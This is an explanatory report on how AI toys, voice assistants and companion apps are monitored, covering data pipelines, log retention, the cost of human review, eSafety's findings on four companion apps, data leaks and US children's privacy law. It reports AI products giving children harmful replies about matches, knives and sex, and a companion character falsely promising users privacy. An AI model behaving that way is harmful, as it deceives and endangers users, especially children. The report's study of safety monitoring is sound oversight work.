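# Oversight of consumer AI products whose outputs no human reviews

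## Why nobody reads what these products say

An AI toy is a stuffed animal, doll or small robot that holds open-ended conversations by sending a child's speech over the internet to a language model. Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa answer spoken questions for a whole household, and companion apps offer AI characters as friends, partners or confidants. These products hold a very large number of private conversations, and no employee sees a reply before the user does. The operator is the company that sells the product to the public. The model provider, often a different company, supplies the language model that produces the replies.

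A language model is a program that has learned patterns from a huge amount of text. It turns what the user says (the input) into a reply (the output) by repeatedly picking a likely next word or part of a word. The picking involves some chance, so the same question can get a different answer the next day. Older talking toys used lines written in advance. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), a report for the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, recounts how Mattel's Hello Barbie, from 2015, sent the child's speech to a server that chose the best fit among thousands of lines from human writers. Somebody at Mattel could read all of those lines before the doll went on sale. A language model composes its replies during the conversation, so tests before sale cover only a sample of what it might say, and nobody can read the rest before a child hears it.

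Operators and model providers try to keep outputs within set limits by using guardrails, a loose term for instructions, training and filters that serve this purpose. The provider trains the model to refuse certain requests, the operator tells it to talk like a friendly bear and avoid violence, and a filter may block what still gets through. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) calls this layering "defence-in-depth". The hope is that one layer will catch what another misses, but some outputs get past them all. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows longer, and two of the seven toys that PIRG tested in 2026 gave sexually explicit answers, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

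### The path of one question

When a child asks a toy bear where the moon goes in the morning, the question typically passes through six stages, and somebody could keep a record at each.

1. The microphone picks up the question. Some toys record only while the child holds down a button, some wait for a wake word, and some record whenever they are on. The toy itself can be very simple. OpenAI's *ElatoAI* (2025), a design for a talking device that anyone can copy, needs little more than a small chip, a microphone, a speaker and a button, because the work happens elsewhere.
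2. Speech recognition software turns the sound into text, on the operator's server or at another company. This stage yields two possible records, the recording and the transcript, and they can disagree. The toy robot Miko 3 sometimes took "Hey Miko" for "CS GO", a shooting game for older teenagers and adults, and began to chat about the game, as Murray and colleagues found. A transcript shows what the software made out, which may not be what the child said.
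3. The operator's server puts together the full input for the model. It adds the operator's instructions, perhaps the child's nickname and age, and some of the earlier conversation. In the research system behind *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026), the model receives the 12 most recent messages and a running summary of everything before them. A record from this stage is the most useful for explaining a bad reply, since it holds nearly everything that shaped it.
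4. The model provider runs the model and returns a reply. The provider can keep its own copy: by default, according to OpenAI's *Your data*, the company's logs for detecting abuse may contain both prompts and responses and last up to 30 days.
5. A filter checks the text. It may check the child's question on the way in, the reply on the way out, or both, and the operator can store its verdicts. Some toys may have no such filter. OpenAI offers its business customers tools for detecting harmful content, but Murray and colleagues could not tell whether toy makers have to use them, or do.
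6. Speech synthesis software turns the reply into a voice and the speaker plays it. The operator can keep the text or the sound file. In the child's room nothing remains.

Some products merge or skip stages. OpenAI's *Voice agents* contrasts a pipeline that the developer controls stage by stage with a single voice model that, according to OpenAI, works directly with audio. A single model gives a filter no intermediate text to check, and the operator has to arrange a transcript separately. *LUMO (Lightweight Unified Multilingual Orchestrator)* (2026) describes an experimental voice assistant that runs all the stages on the device and sends nothing to any company.

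Operators differ just as much in what they keep. Curio, a Californian maker of AI plush toys, turns recordings into transcripts, deletes the recordings, and lets parents read the transcripts for 90 days before deleting those too. FoloToy, which makes the teddy bear Kumma, keeps recordings and transcripts for no more than 24 hours and does not show them to parents, according to its *Privacy Policy* (2025). FoloToy also says that its model providers, including OpenAI, store nothing. OpenAI's default retention period is 30 days, so this can be true only if the two companies have agreed on an exception, and FoloToy does not say whether they have.

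A voice assistant follows the same path, though its operator is usually a large company with its own servers and often its own models. Much of the traffic is short requests for music, timers or the weather. Operators have tended to keep these records too long. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer regulator, obtained $25 million from Amazon because it kept Alexa recordings and transcripts of children after their parents had asked for them to be deleted. The Markup's *We Tested Kids' Smart Toys for Privacy* (2024) mentions the case.

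Users of companion apps mostly type, so the conversation starts as text and needs no speech stages. It may run for months with the same character. Brigham, Qin and Kohno (2026), in *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*, searched the two main app stores and found 489 distinct apps that offered a lasting character, open-ended conversation and AI-written replies.

### Three meanings of "nobody reads"

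An operator can truthfully say that it reviews conversations even if nobody reviews them in time to stop a reply. It can also say that it stores nothing, which sounds reassuring but means that nobody could check what the product said. The phrase "nobody reads" covers three conditions with different causes.

For practically every product of this kind, whatever its budget, nobody reads the outputs in real time. In OpenAI's example device, a question goes to the model and the answer comes back as speech in under two seconds. A person would need longer than that to read the conversation, judge the next reply and approve it, and the delay would ruin the conversation, so only software can check replies before they reach the user.

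Some products keep a record of their conversations that no one reads. Reading it is expensive and intrusive. Many parents fear a stranger going through their child's bedtime talk, and 42% want AI toys to save no data at all, according to a poll in Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). Many operators are also small. China alone has more than 1,500 AI toy companies, and starting one takes little. Futurism reported that PIRG got developer access to several large providers' models with an email address and a credit card, then built a chatbot for a pretend teddy bear on three platforms in under 15 minutes each. A firm that can launch a product in an afternoon may never have hired anyone to review what it says. Some operators leave the reading to parents, but none of the toys that Murray and colleagues tried in 2025 alerted parents when a worrying subject came up, so parents had to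 think to open the app themselves.

Sometimes nobody can read the conversations because the operator never recorded them, has deleted them, or holds them in a form it cannot open. Under FoloToy's stated rules, Kumma's conversations become unreadable within a day. In other cases, one company has no record but another does. Under zero data retention, a model provider keeps no copy of a customer's conversations, but the operator that bought the service may keep every word. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was testing a system meant to detect misuse without keeping business customers' data, while Anthropic required 30 days of retention from business customers for two of its most capable models. Even under zero retention, OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material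 so that people can review and report them, according to its *Our commitment to zero data retention*.

Hiring reviewers helps when nobody is reading the records, but reviewers can't read records that have been deleted, and their review comes too late for a child who has already heard the reply.

### Why users rarely raise the alarm

If the operator isn't reading the outputs, users might still complain about bad ones. Complaints catch problems fairly well for most consumer products, but they miss many with these AI products.

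The only person who hears an AI toy's reply may be a four-year-old. Children aged five and under cannot reliably tell AI from a real person, according to Common Sense Media, and Brookings' *What happens when the toy talks back?* cites research on how easily young children confuse pretend bonds with real ones. A child that age has no reason to think something is wrong when a toy gives a friendly explanation of how to light a match, and may not tell a parent about it. Parents may have little other information. The Miko 3 robot gave them a weekly summary without transcripts, and in one week of testing the summary showed 19 minutes of use when researchers had used the robot for over an hour.

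Common Sense Media's figures give some idea of how much parents miss. Among parents whose children use AI toys, 4% said that the toy had said something inappropriate and 33% were not sure. The organisation's own testers rated 27% of the outputs in their assessment as inappropriate for children. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of parents and the second is a share of replies. The testers also asked about sensitive subjects on purpose, so ordinary play must produce a much lower rate. But even if the true rate were a hundred times lower, at 0.27% of replies, a child who heard 1,000 replies would have about a 93% chance of hearing at least one inappropriate one (1 − 0.9973¹⁰⁰⁰), assuming such replies occurred at random. In practice they cluster in certain conversations, which lowers that chance, and parents may be more tolerant than the testers. Even so,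 the 4% figure seems to depend more on how much parents notice than on how often toys say something inappropriate.

Adults who use companion apps can read the replies and complain about them. Reviews of the companion app Replika in Google's app store include complaints about unwanted sexual messages. But a user may welcome a reply that agrees with their plan to stop eating or to cut off a worried sister, and so have no complaint to make. Attachment makes complaints even less likely. Brigham and colleagues cite research in which users grieved over the loss of an AI companion, and a person who would grieve has a reason not to report a character that the operator might then alter or remove.

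A toy that breaks is much easier to oversee than one that gives a harmful reply. The broken part remains, a doctor treats the cut finger, and other copies of the toy have the same sharp edge. US emergency rooms handle at least 150,000 toy-related injuries and deaths a year among children 14 and under, and regulators can count them from the records. Lead paint is a closer comparison because nobody can see the lead and the damage may take years to show, but a laboratory can measure the lead in any copy of the toy and compare it with a legal limit. A harmful reply is harder to check because a parent who asks the same toy the same question may get a good answer. Without a log, the parent has nothing to show the operator.

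### What it would take to read everything

Users of a hypothetical AI product hold 200,000 conversations with it a day. Four of these are seriously harmful; for example, the product explains to a small child how to use matches or encourages someone to self-harm. The prevalence, the share of all conversations that are harmful, is therefore 1 in 50,000 (0.002%). That adds up to 1,460 harmful conversations a year. A real operator would know the total number of conversations from its servers but would have to estimate how many were harmful.

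Keeping the conversations is cheap. At the sound quality of OpenAI's example device, 12 kilobits a second, a five-minute conversation takes up less than half a megabyte, and a whole day's traffic about 90 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Reading them is another matter. Assume that a reviewer needs three minutes for each transcript and can read attentively for six hours in a shift:

- 200,000 conversations × 3 minutes = 10,000 hours of reading a day
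- 10,000 hours ÷ 6 hours = about 1,670 reviewers on duty every day
- 1,670 × 7/5, to cover weekends = about 2,330 reviewers on the payroll, before holidays and sickness

Paying reviewers $20 an hour for eight paid hours a shift would cost about $97 million a year, or $1.33 a conversation. For a child who talks to the toy once a day, that is $40 a month. FoloToy was introducing a subscription in 2025 at $4.90. Even if reviewers spent only one minute on each transcript, the operator would still need nearly 780 of them.

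Human review would also be nearly impossible to do well. A reviewer reading 120 conversations a shift would see a seriously harmful one about once in 417 shifts, or more than a year and a half of full-time work, and would have to recognise it after some 50,000 harmless ones.

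## How to find out who is watching a product

Since no company can have people read everything, oversight of a product depends on the records, software and staff the company pays for. Customers can't see any of these, and asking the product doesn't help. When two consumer groups tested Character.AI, a companion app with thousands of AI characters, a character posing as a therapist told them that "Anything you share here stays just between you and me". *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes the line from a filing by state attorneys general. But the company kept its users' conversations. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put them up for sale. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that, according to the attorneys general, the data include the chat histories of more than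 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors.

The questions therefore have to go to the operator, the model provider and sometimes an outside host, a company that runs a model on its own computers for an operator that doesn't want to run it itself. Each company can keep records and check conversations, but each may assume that another is doing it.

### The questions

A good model is the FTC's *Order to File a Special Report*, which the Federal Trade Commission sent to seven chatbot companies in September 2025. An official of each company has to swear to the answers. The order has 23 items, many of them about revenue and advertising. Someone who only wants to know who is watching can manage with seven questions, put separately to every company involved:

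1. Which companies handle a conversation, and what does each of them do? The answer should name the provider and the host of every model in use.
2. Does each company keep a record? What is in it (recordings, transcripts, the full input to the model), how long does it last, and who can open it?
3. Does software check inputs, outputs or both? Does it do so on every model, and for which kinds of harm?
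4. Who reads the flags, the marks that this software puts on possibly harmful conversations? How many people do it, with what training, and at what hours?
5. How often is the software wrong? Who measured that, when, and on which conversations?
6. How does a user or parent report a bad reply? How many reports arrive each month, and how many does somebody investigate?
7. Who can change or withdraw the product when a flag turns out to be serious, and can the staff reach that person on a Sunday night?

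The third question has several parts because a company can truthfully answer "yes, we filter" when it checks very little. A filter on inputs alone will miss a harmful reply to an innocent question, which is the main worry with a small child. Many products also use several models, perhaps one for text and another for pictures, and a filter on one doesn't cover the others.

Most of these questions call for a number or a short sentence. "No" and "we don't know" are useful answers, but a statement that the company takes safety seriously isn't. An easy way to test the answers is to ask about the last flag that a person read, including when the software raised it, when somebody opened it, and what the company did next. A company that reads its flags should be able to find this example in an afternoon.

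### What four companion apps told the Australian regulator

The most detailed public answers so far appear to come from Australia. On 16 October 2025 the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, sent notices to the companies behind four companion apps: Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi. The regulator asked what the companies had been doing from July to September 2025. *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, which eSafety published in March 2026, summarises the replies. Children in Australia used all four apps. In a survey of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17, 5% had used Character.AI, 1% had used Chai, and smaller shares had used the other two.

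The companies had to answer eSafety's notices, which are enforceable and carry civil penalties, according to its *Responses to transparency notices*. But eSafety did no technical tests or research of its own to verify the replies, and it withheld some details from publication. A company has little reason to invent a gap in its own safeguards, so its admissions are more reliable than its claims of good practice. For example, eSafety lists Chai among the apps that did not direct users to help when software detected self-harm in their messages, but Chai stated that it switched such users to a model offering "resources and de-escalation for self-harm", which only a test could confirm.

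The table gives how many staff at each company were responsible for safety at the end of September 2025, and how many reports the company confirmed as breaches of its own rules during the three months. The reports came from users and other sources worldwide.

| App | Safety staff | Pornography reports | Child sexual exploitation and abuse reports | Self-harm reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 37 | 3,164 | 1,527 | 642 |
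| Chai | 6.5 | 504 | 8 | 28 |
| Chub AI | 0 | no rule | 47 | no specific rule |
| Nomi | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Character.AI's 37 safety staff were 16 moderators (11 of them contractors), five engineers who spent at least half their time on safety, and 16 others. Chai's total of 6.5 included engineers who spent up to 40% of their time on safety. Nomi said its seven employees all spent time on safety, but none was dedicated to it.

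eSafety published nothing about working hours, but simple arithmetic sets a limit. A week has 168 hours, so it takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each to keep one person on duty at all times. Character.AI's 16 moderators could have kept three or four people on duty around the clock, before holidays and sickness, for a service with users all over the world. Chai could barely have kept one. At Chub AI and Nomi, a problem that came up at night probably waited until somebody happened to look.

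The counts of confirmed reports are harder to interpret, and a low count is weak evidence that a product is safe. Character.AI confirmed 5,333, about 58 a day. Chub AI confirmed none about pornography or self-harm, but its terms of service did not mention pornography or specifically forbid encouraging self-harm, so it had little basis for confirming such reports. All 47 of its reports concerned drawings and came from "trusted flaggers", people or bodies with recognised expertise in harmful online content. Character.AI also confirmed about 190 times as many reports of child sexual exploitation and abuse as Chai did. User numbers alone are unlikely to explain this difference. About five times as many Australian children had used Character.AI as Chai, though the ratio among users worldwide may be different. The two products may produce different amounts of such material, or one company may make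 reporting easier or confirm reports more readily.

#### Checks on inputs and outputs

eSafety asked each company which of its models had software checking what users typed and what the model replied. It asked separately about child sexual exploitation and abuse, self-harm and pornography. The figures for the first category cover only new material, meaning material that is not already in a database of known images.

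| App | Models with a check on inputs | Models with a check on outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | all | 89%; the other 11% were out of scope |
| Chai | 33%, plus 11% at an outside host; 22% had none | 22%; 11% had none |
| Chub AI | 56% for child abuse material; none for self-harm or pornography | none |
| Nomi | 67% for child abuse material; 50% for self-harm and pornography | 50% for child abuse material; conflicting figures for the rest |

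The rest of Chai's models were out of scope, because eSafety would not expect checks on, for example, a model that only turns text into speech. Chub AI's only check on inputs for new child abuse material was a list of forbidden words and phrases. For outputs, it relied on choosing models it believed were less likely to generate adult content, but did not verify that they were.

The report gives conflicting figures for the share of Nomi's models that lack an output check. In the main text, the shares are 17% for self-harm and 33% for pornography, while in the chart caption they are 83% and 67%. The two figures for each category add up to 100%, so one version probably swaps the checked and unchecked models, but the report doesn't make clear which version is right. According to the main text, Nomi's main proprietary model had no output check for pornography.

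That detail matters more than the percentages, because one unchecked model may handle most of a product's conversations. The products also seem to have very few models. eSafety published only percentages, but those for Chai and Chub AI are consistent with nine models each, and Nomi's with six, so 11% of Chai's models is probably a single model. Anyone who asks question 3 should also ask what fraction of conversations goes through each model.

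#### Error rates

None of the four companies gave eSafety a numerical error rate for its checking software. Chub AI had no error rates for any of its tools. Nomi said that figures for some tools had been available more than a year earlier but that it no longer recorded them, and it did not know the rates for other tools. Chai described its tools' error rates only as high, medium or low.

Character.AI also gave no error rate, but said that it measured precision (the share of flagged conversations that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful conversations that the software flags), and that it tested how common harmful content was. These measures are more useful than the error rate eSafety asked for, which is the percentage of all the software's predictions that are wrong. If one conversation in 50,000 is seriously harmful, software that never flags anything has an error rate of only 0.002%.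 However, the published report gives no values for Character.AI's precision or recall, so readers can't tell how well the software did.

#### Changes since the notices

All four companies made changes after the period the notices covered. Chub AI withdrew from Australia. Character.AI introduced age checks for Australian users in early 2026 and removed open-ended chat for those under 18. It was also developing software to detect distress in users' messages. Chai ended free access in Australia in March 2026, began redirecting some harmful prompts as users sent them, and improved its system for user reports. Nomi improved its detection of child sexual abuse material and self-harm, and added a hidden instruction for its characters to reject both. It has also committed to more age checks, according to eSafety.

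More of these changes affect who can use the apps than who is watching them. They should reduce the number of children exposed in Australia, but eSafety lists no additional safety staff at any of the four companies. Character.AI's bankruptcy has since also made its answers out of date. *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to the attorneys general fighting the sale, the company promised users it would never sell their data. An answer to question 2 holds only while the same company owns the records, so it is worth asking what happens to them in a sale.

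### When each company leaves the watching to another

Chai's reply to eSafety shows how a check can go missing between two firms. Chai used software to prevent harmful outputs on the models it ran itself. For another model that it owned, it relied on an outside partner "to both host the model and implement safety mechanisms". The partner checked users' inputs to that model but not its outputs.

Chai argued that checking inputs resulted in harmful outputs "being blocked at the infrastructure level". This is partly true, because the model never writes self-harm instructions if the host blocks the request for them. But a companion character can also turn a conversation towards self-harm or sex after an ordinary message, which an input filter wouldn't block. Chai would have found this gap by asking its partner question 3, though perhaps it did ask and accepted the answer. eSafety considers an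 operator fully responsible for any model it owns. For models from elsewhere, the operator still has the ability and the responsibility to filter inputs and outputs.

An operator that downloads a model and runs it itself has no model provider keeping a log or looking for misuse, so nobody checks the outputs unless the operator does. All of Chub AI's models, for example, were versions that members of open online communities had adapted and shared for anyone to use.

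Most AI toys depend on a large model provider. OpenAI, Meta and xAI bar children under 13 from their own chatbots, and Anthropic bars everyone under 18, but these limits do not seem to cover toys that other companies build on the same models. Landymore reports in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that OpenAI has said toy makers are responsible for keeping minors safe. Google forbids developers to use its models in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five AI toys online whose sellers claimed to use Google's models.

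PIRG also tested what the providers ask new customers. Gadget Review's *20+ "Kids" Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* reports that PIRG signed up as "PIRG AI Toy Inc." and that only Anthropic asked whether the product was for minors. PIRG could still build its pretend teddy bear on Anthropic's platform too, according to *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* (2026). RJ Cross, who co-wrote PIRG's report, told Landymore that an AI company should at least have a list of everyone who says they want to make a product for children.

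A provider can reasonably leave child safety to the toy maker, but only if it knows which of its customers make toys and checks that they can do the job. The toy maker knows the age of the children it sells to, writes the instructions and can change the toy, while the provider receives text from a great many products and may not know that a given request comes from a four-year-old. But the toy maker may be a handful of people with no safety staff, and the provider may have better software and a longer record.

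The providers say they do watch their customers. In November 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson told Veltman (2025), in *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys*, that the company has rules for developers and "we monitor and enforce them". OpenAI later told PIRG, in a statement Landymore quotes, that it also runs classifiers, software that sorts text into categories, to help stop people from using its services to harm minors. It could do this with the logs it keeps by default.

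Those statements don't reveal whether the classifiers check outputs as well as inputs, how often they are wrong, who reads the flags, or how many toy makers OpenAI has warned or cut off. The known cases suggest the monitoring has limits. OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day after PIRG published its conversations with Kumma. A month later, OpenAI was still investigating whether a toy from another company, Alilo, was using its service, according to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. OpenAI may have caught other toy makers without announcing it, but a provider that wants credit for its monitoring could publish how many cases it found before an outsider did.

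### What toy makers and voice assistant companies have disclosed

No AI toy maker appears to have published anything comparable to the eSafety figures. Common Sense Media found that AI toys collect voice recordings, transcripts and data on behaviour, so the raw material for such figures exists. The companies mostly release reassurances instead. According to CNN, FoloToy said it had put Kumma back on sale "after a rigorous review, testing, and reinforcement of our safety modules", but that statement answers none of the seven questions. Curio told Veltman that its guardrails are "meticulously designed" and that it encourages parents, who are its customers, to monitor conversations in its app.

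Privacy policies can be more informative because they sometimes name the other companies involved. Curio's lists three that may collect children's data: Kids Web Services, Azure Cognitive Services and OpenAI. Miko's refers only to broad groups such as service providers, business partners and advertising partners, according to *AI toys are telling kids how to find knives, and senators are mad*. A parent or inspector who wants to question Miko's partners must first ask for their names.

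In December 2025, US senators wrote to six toy makers, including Mattel, Miko, Curio and FoloToy, seeking more information. In March 2026, another letter, published by the Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand (2026), urged the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to use its full authority against companies that deceive the public about AI toys. Companies don't have to answer a letter from senators, but the FTC can order them to respond.

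So far, the FTC has used that power only on chatbot companies. Its September 2025 order went to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI (FTC, 2025). The order defines an AI companion broadly enough to include a program that people reach through a device, so a talking bear would seem to qualify, but no toy maker is on the list. The list also leaves out Amazon and Apple, which make the voice assistants Alexa and Siri, but includes Alphabet, which owns Google. The four companies that eSafety questioned all run companion apps, so neither inquiry has yet produced public figures on who checks what a voice assistant says.

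The seven companies had 45 days to reply, and the FTC was beginning to receive responses in November 2025, according to MLex's *US FTC gets responses to chatbot survey as it prioritizes kids' privacy*. In June 2026, *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says* (Miller and Swift, 2026) described the FTC's report as still "forthcoming", and it doesn't seem to have appeared since. The report may not help anyone judge a particular product, because the FTC promises in its order to report confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymous form. Readers could therefore learn how many of the seven companies have people reading flags without learning which ones.

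## What to record, and what privacy law allows

To find out what a product said, an operator needs a log of the conversation and the software settings that produced it. The log also contains private conversation, much of it from children, that a thief, a curious employee or a future owner of the company could read. Some parts of the log help an investigation a great deal but reveal little about the user, so keeping only part of it is better than keeping everything or nothing.

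### What each record makes possible

Operators use logs to reconstruct an incident, to estimate how often the same fault occurs, and to replay the conversation after a fix.

| Record | Reconstructing | Estimating frequency | Replaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | useful if the transcript is in doubt | little use | only for speech recognition faults |
| Transcript of both sides | essential | essential for a sample | essential |
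| Full input to the model | essential for finding the cause | little use | essential |
| Monitor scores | useful | useful if the error rates are known | useful for comparison |
| Model and instruction versions | essential for finding the cause | useful for comparing versions | essential |
| Session length and number of replies | useful | essential | little use |

Audio is the easiest record to do without. It can show what a child said when the transcript is wrong, as when the Miko 3 robot transcribed "Hey Miko" as "CS GO", but it also contains the child's voice, which software can use to recognise the child elsewhere. An operator could keep recordings from a few consenting families to measure how often speech recognition makes mistakes, and delete all other recordings once it has transcribed them.

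To replay a conversation that led to a bad answer, the operator needs all the earlier messages and the child's profile as the model received it. Given only the last question, the model may produce a harmless reply. The operator also needs the exact version of its instructions to the model and of the model itself, because a provider can update a model without changing its name. Even with a perfect record, the operator has to run the conversation many times, because the replies vary.

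Companies also change providers. In a February 2026 letter to Curio, published by the Office of Senator Blackburn, two senators pointed out that the company's privacy policy no longer listed OpenAI or Perplexity among the companies that collect children's data. A parent who complains in March about something a toy said in October may be complaining about a model the toy no longer uses, and nobody can tell without a version record.

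Recording session length reveals almost nothing private about users, and it can help an operator find where harm is concentrated. Suppose that 2,000 of the 200,000 daily conversations with the hypothetical product described earlier last more than an hour, and that two of the day's four seriously harmful conversations are among them. The rate of serious harm is then 1 in 1,000 for long conversations and 1 in 99,000 for the others. An operator with those figures would probably limit session length before trying anything more complicated.

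### One log entry, field by field

In this invented example, a six-year-old talks to an AI toy about candles, and in its 31st reply the toy explains how to strike a match. A software monitor that checks conversations for harm flags the reply. The last two columns show how long the operator normally keeps each field, and how long it keeps the field if a monitor flags the conversation or a parent complains.

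| Field | Example | Ordinary conversation | Flag or complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation number, random and new each time | 7F3A91 | 30 days | 180 days |
| Link to the family's account, in a separate database | account 55120 | 30 days | 180 days |
| Start, length, number of replies | 12 November 2026, 18:42; 26 minutes; 44 replies | 30 days, then daily totals only | 180 days, then daily totals only |
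| Recording of the child | deleted after transcription | seconds | seconds |
| Transcript of both sides | talk about candles; matches in reply 31 | 30 days | 180 days |
| Full input for each reply | age band, 12 recent messages, summary | 30 days | 180 days |
| Versions in use | dated model version; instructions no. 37 | 30 days, then daily totals only | 180 days, then daily totals only |
| Monitor version and score | version 12; danger score 0.91, flag at 0.80 | 30 days, then daily totals only | 180 days, then daily totals only |
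| Who opened the transcript, and when | reviewer 4, 13 November, 09:10 | 1 year | 1 year |

The operator stores the text of instructions no. 37 once, outside the log, and can keep it indefinitely because the text contains nothing about any child. The daily totals are just counts, such as how many conversations each model version handled and how many the monitor flagged.

No law sets these periods. Thirty days is a guess at how long parents take to complain, and an operator with a year of complaints could measure this instead. The 180 days leave time to investigate a flag, fix the fault and replay the conversation. The operator can then write an invented conversation that triggers the same fault, keep it for future tests and delete the child's words. An injury or a lawsuit would call for a longer hold, and a named person should decide when it ends.

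The operator needs the separate account link to find a family's conversations when a parent asks for deletion. If the operator removed every link at once, a thief would learn less, but the operator couldn't carry out these requests. Removing the link also doesn't make a transcript anonymous, because small children tell toys their names, their sisters' names and where they go to school.

### The Bondu exposure

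*Hacking An AI Children's Toy* (Thacker, 2026) describes what can happen to such a log. A neighbour who had ordered two AI toys from a company called Bondu asked Joseph Thacker, a security researcher, whether they were safe. Thacker brought in a friend, Joel Margolis. About half an hour into the search, on 10 January 2026, Margolis noticed an unfamiliar Bondu address in a list that the company's servers send to web browsers. The page there had a "Login with Google" button. Margolis logged in with an ordinary Google account and reached the company's administration panel.

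The two researchers could read every transcript of children's conversations with the toy, which was marketed for ages three to nine. US Senator Hassan (2026), who wrote to Bondu's chief executive about the case, put the number of transcripts at more than 50,000. The panel also showed children's names and birth dates, the names of family members, each child's likes and dislikes, and the goals that parents had set. The researchers could also restart the toys and change their software. A second flaw let anyone fetch a child's profile by guessing its number.

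The portal that exposed the toy's conversations to strangers was meant for overseeing the product. WIRED, which reported the exposure, said the portal was for parents to check on their children's conversations and for staff to monitor the toy. Thacker took it for an internal staff panel.

Bondu reacted quickly once the right person knew about the flaws. Margolis emailed the support team at 4:43 in the afternoon, wrote to the chief executive on LinkedIn an hour later, and sent the full report at 6:44. The panel was offline by 6:54, and Bondu fixed the flaws by the next day. It then checked its access records and found no intruders other than the two researchers. The known damage is therefore small, and Bondu could say so only because it had recorded who opened the panel.

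Bondu was right to delete audio automatically after a set period and to prevent anyone from listening in through the microphone. But it kept the transcripts, which are easier to search than recordings and just as revealing. Hassan noted that Bondu's website promised to show personal data only to "authorized core team members" who needed it, while Thacker reports that the whole team had access because everyone shared customer support work. If Bondu had deleted transcripts after 30 days and shown support staff only the data of the family they were helping, the same mistake with the login page would have exposed far less.

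### Other ways that logs get out

A month later, staff for two senators found a similar problem at Miko. They recorded the network traffic of a Miko 3 robot and discovered that anyone could download what appeared to be all of the toy's audio replies since December 2025. Thousands, if not tens of thousands, of conversations were affected, according to the letter to Miko from the Office of Senator Blackburn (2026). Miko took the files down after receiving the letter, according to Office of Senator Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Blackburn Demand Answers from Toy Maker for Exposing Sensitive Data*.

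Keeping only a product's outputs reduces the privacy risk less than an operator might expect. The Miko files held only the toy's side of the conversations, but its replies often included names and details of what the child had said, because a friendly toy repeats things back.

Companion apps have leaked larger collections. Malwarebytes' *Millions of (very) private chats exposed by two AI companion apps* (2025) reports that the Hong Kong maker of Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat left a message-handling system open to the internet, exposing intimate conversations from over 400,000 users. The system stayed open from late August to mid-September 2025, according to heise online's *Intimate conversations with AI chatbots were visible to everyone*. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that Chat & Ask AI, a general chatbot app that claims more than 50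 million users, exposed hundreds of millions of messages, including requests for help with suicide notes.

A user's chat logs may leak from a company the user has never heard of. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) describes an open storage folder at 302.ai, an intermediary between customers and AI models, that held more than 144,000 chat logs containing personal information. Nobody has confirmed that criminals opened the folder. 404 Media reported that access keys left in the code of Rabbit, a voice assistant maker, would have let outsiders download every response its device had ever given.

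Outsiders found all of these openings, and companies don't always answer their warnings. Several years before AI toys, CloudPets, a brand of internet-connected soft toys, exposed children's voice messages. The security researcher Troy Hunt recounts that someone tried three times to warn the company and heard nothing. An operator that keeps conversations should at least publish an address for security reports and have someone check it, including at weekends.

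#### Selling the log

Character.AI's stored conversations may pass to a new owner through a bankruptcy sale, without any leak. On 2 December 2026, the company said that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the auction for its platform with a bid of over $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) denies that the platform is being sold to a data buyer. It says that the new owner will run the service and receive the chat histories so that users can keep using them. The deal excludes accounts of users under 18. The bankruptcy court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

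Forty-two attorneys general had objected to an earlier version of the plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats. That version would have let the buyer ignore Character.AI's privacy policy and refuse deletion requests, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). The data for sale included the risk scores Character.AI had given to users it flagged. Scores that help a safety team find suicidal users would let anyone else who obtained them do the same, so monitor scores need the same protection and deletion dates as the conversations.

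North Carolina's attorney general said the court has ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of user data (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale*, 2026). Leaving out minors' accounts only partly answers the most serious objection, because the collection probably still includes data from children who signed up as adults.

### US law on children's conversations

The main American law is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998, which the FTC implements through a rule. It covers online services directed to children under 13, and other services whose operators actually know they are collecting information from a child under 13. This clearly includes AI toys for young children, but mostly excludes companion apps for adults, and the law doesn't protect teenagers on any service.

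The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) requires an operator to notify parents and obtain their verifiable consent before collecting a child's personal information. The operator must take reasonable steps to check that the person consenting is a parent. Parents can review the information collected, have it deleted and forbid further collection. A recording of a child's voice counts as personal information, as does a transcript that the operator links to an account or device.

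The FTC amended the rule in 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Several bear on logs:

- Personal information now includes biometric identifiers, such as voiceprints, that software can use to recognise someone.
- An operator may collect a child's voice without parental consent if it uses the recording only to answer the child's request, collects no other personal information with it, doesn't disclose it and deletes it immediately. A toy that remembers the child's name falls outside this exception.
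- Parents must be able to refuse disclosure to other companies unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC doesn't regard training AI as integral.
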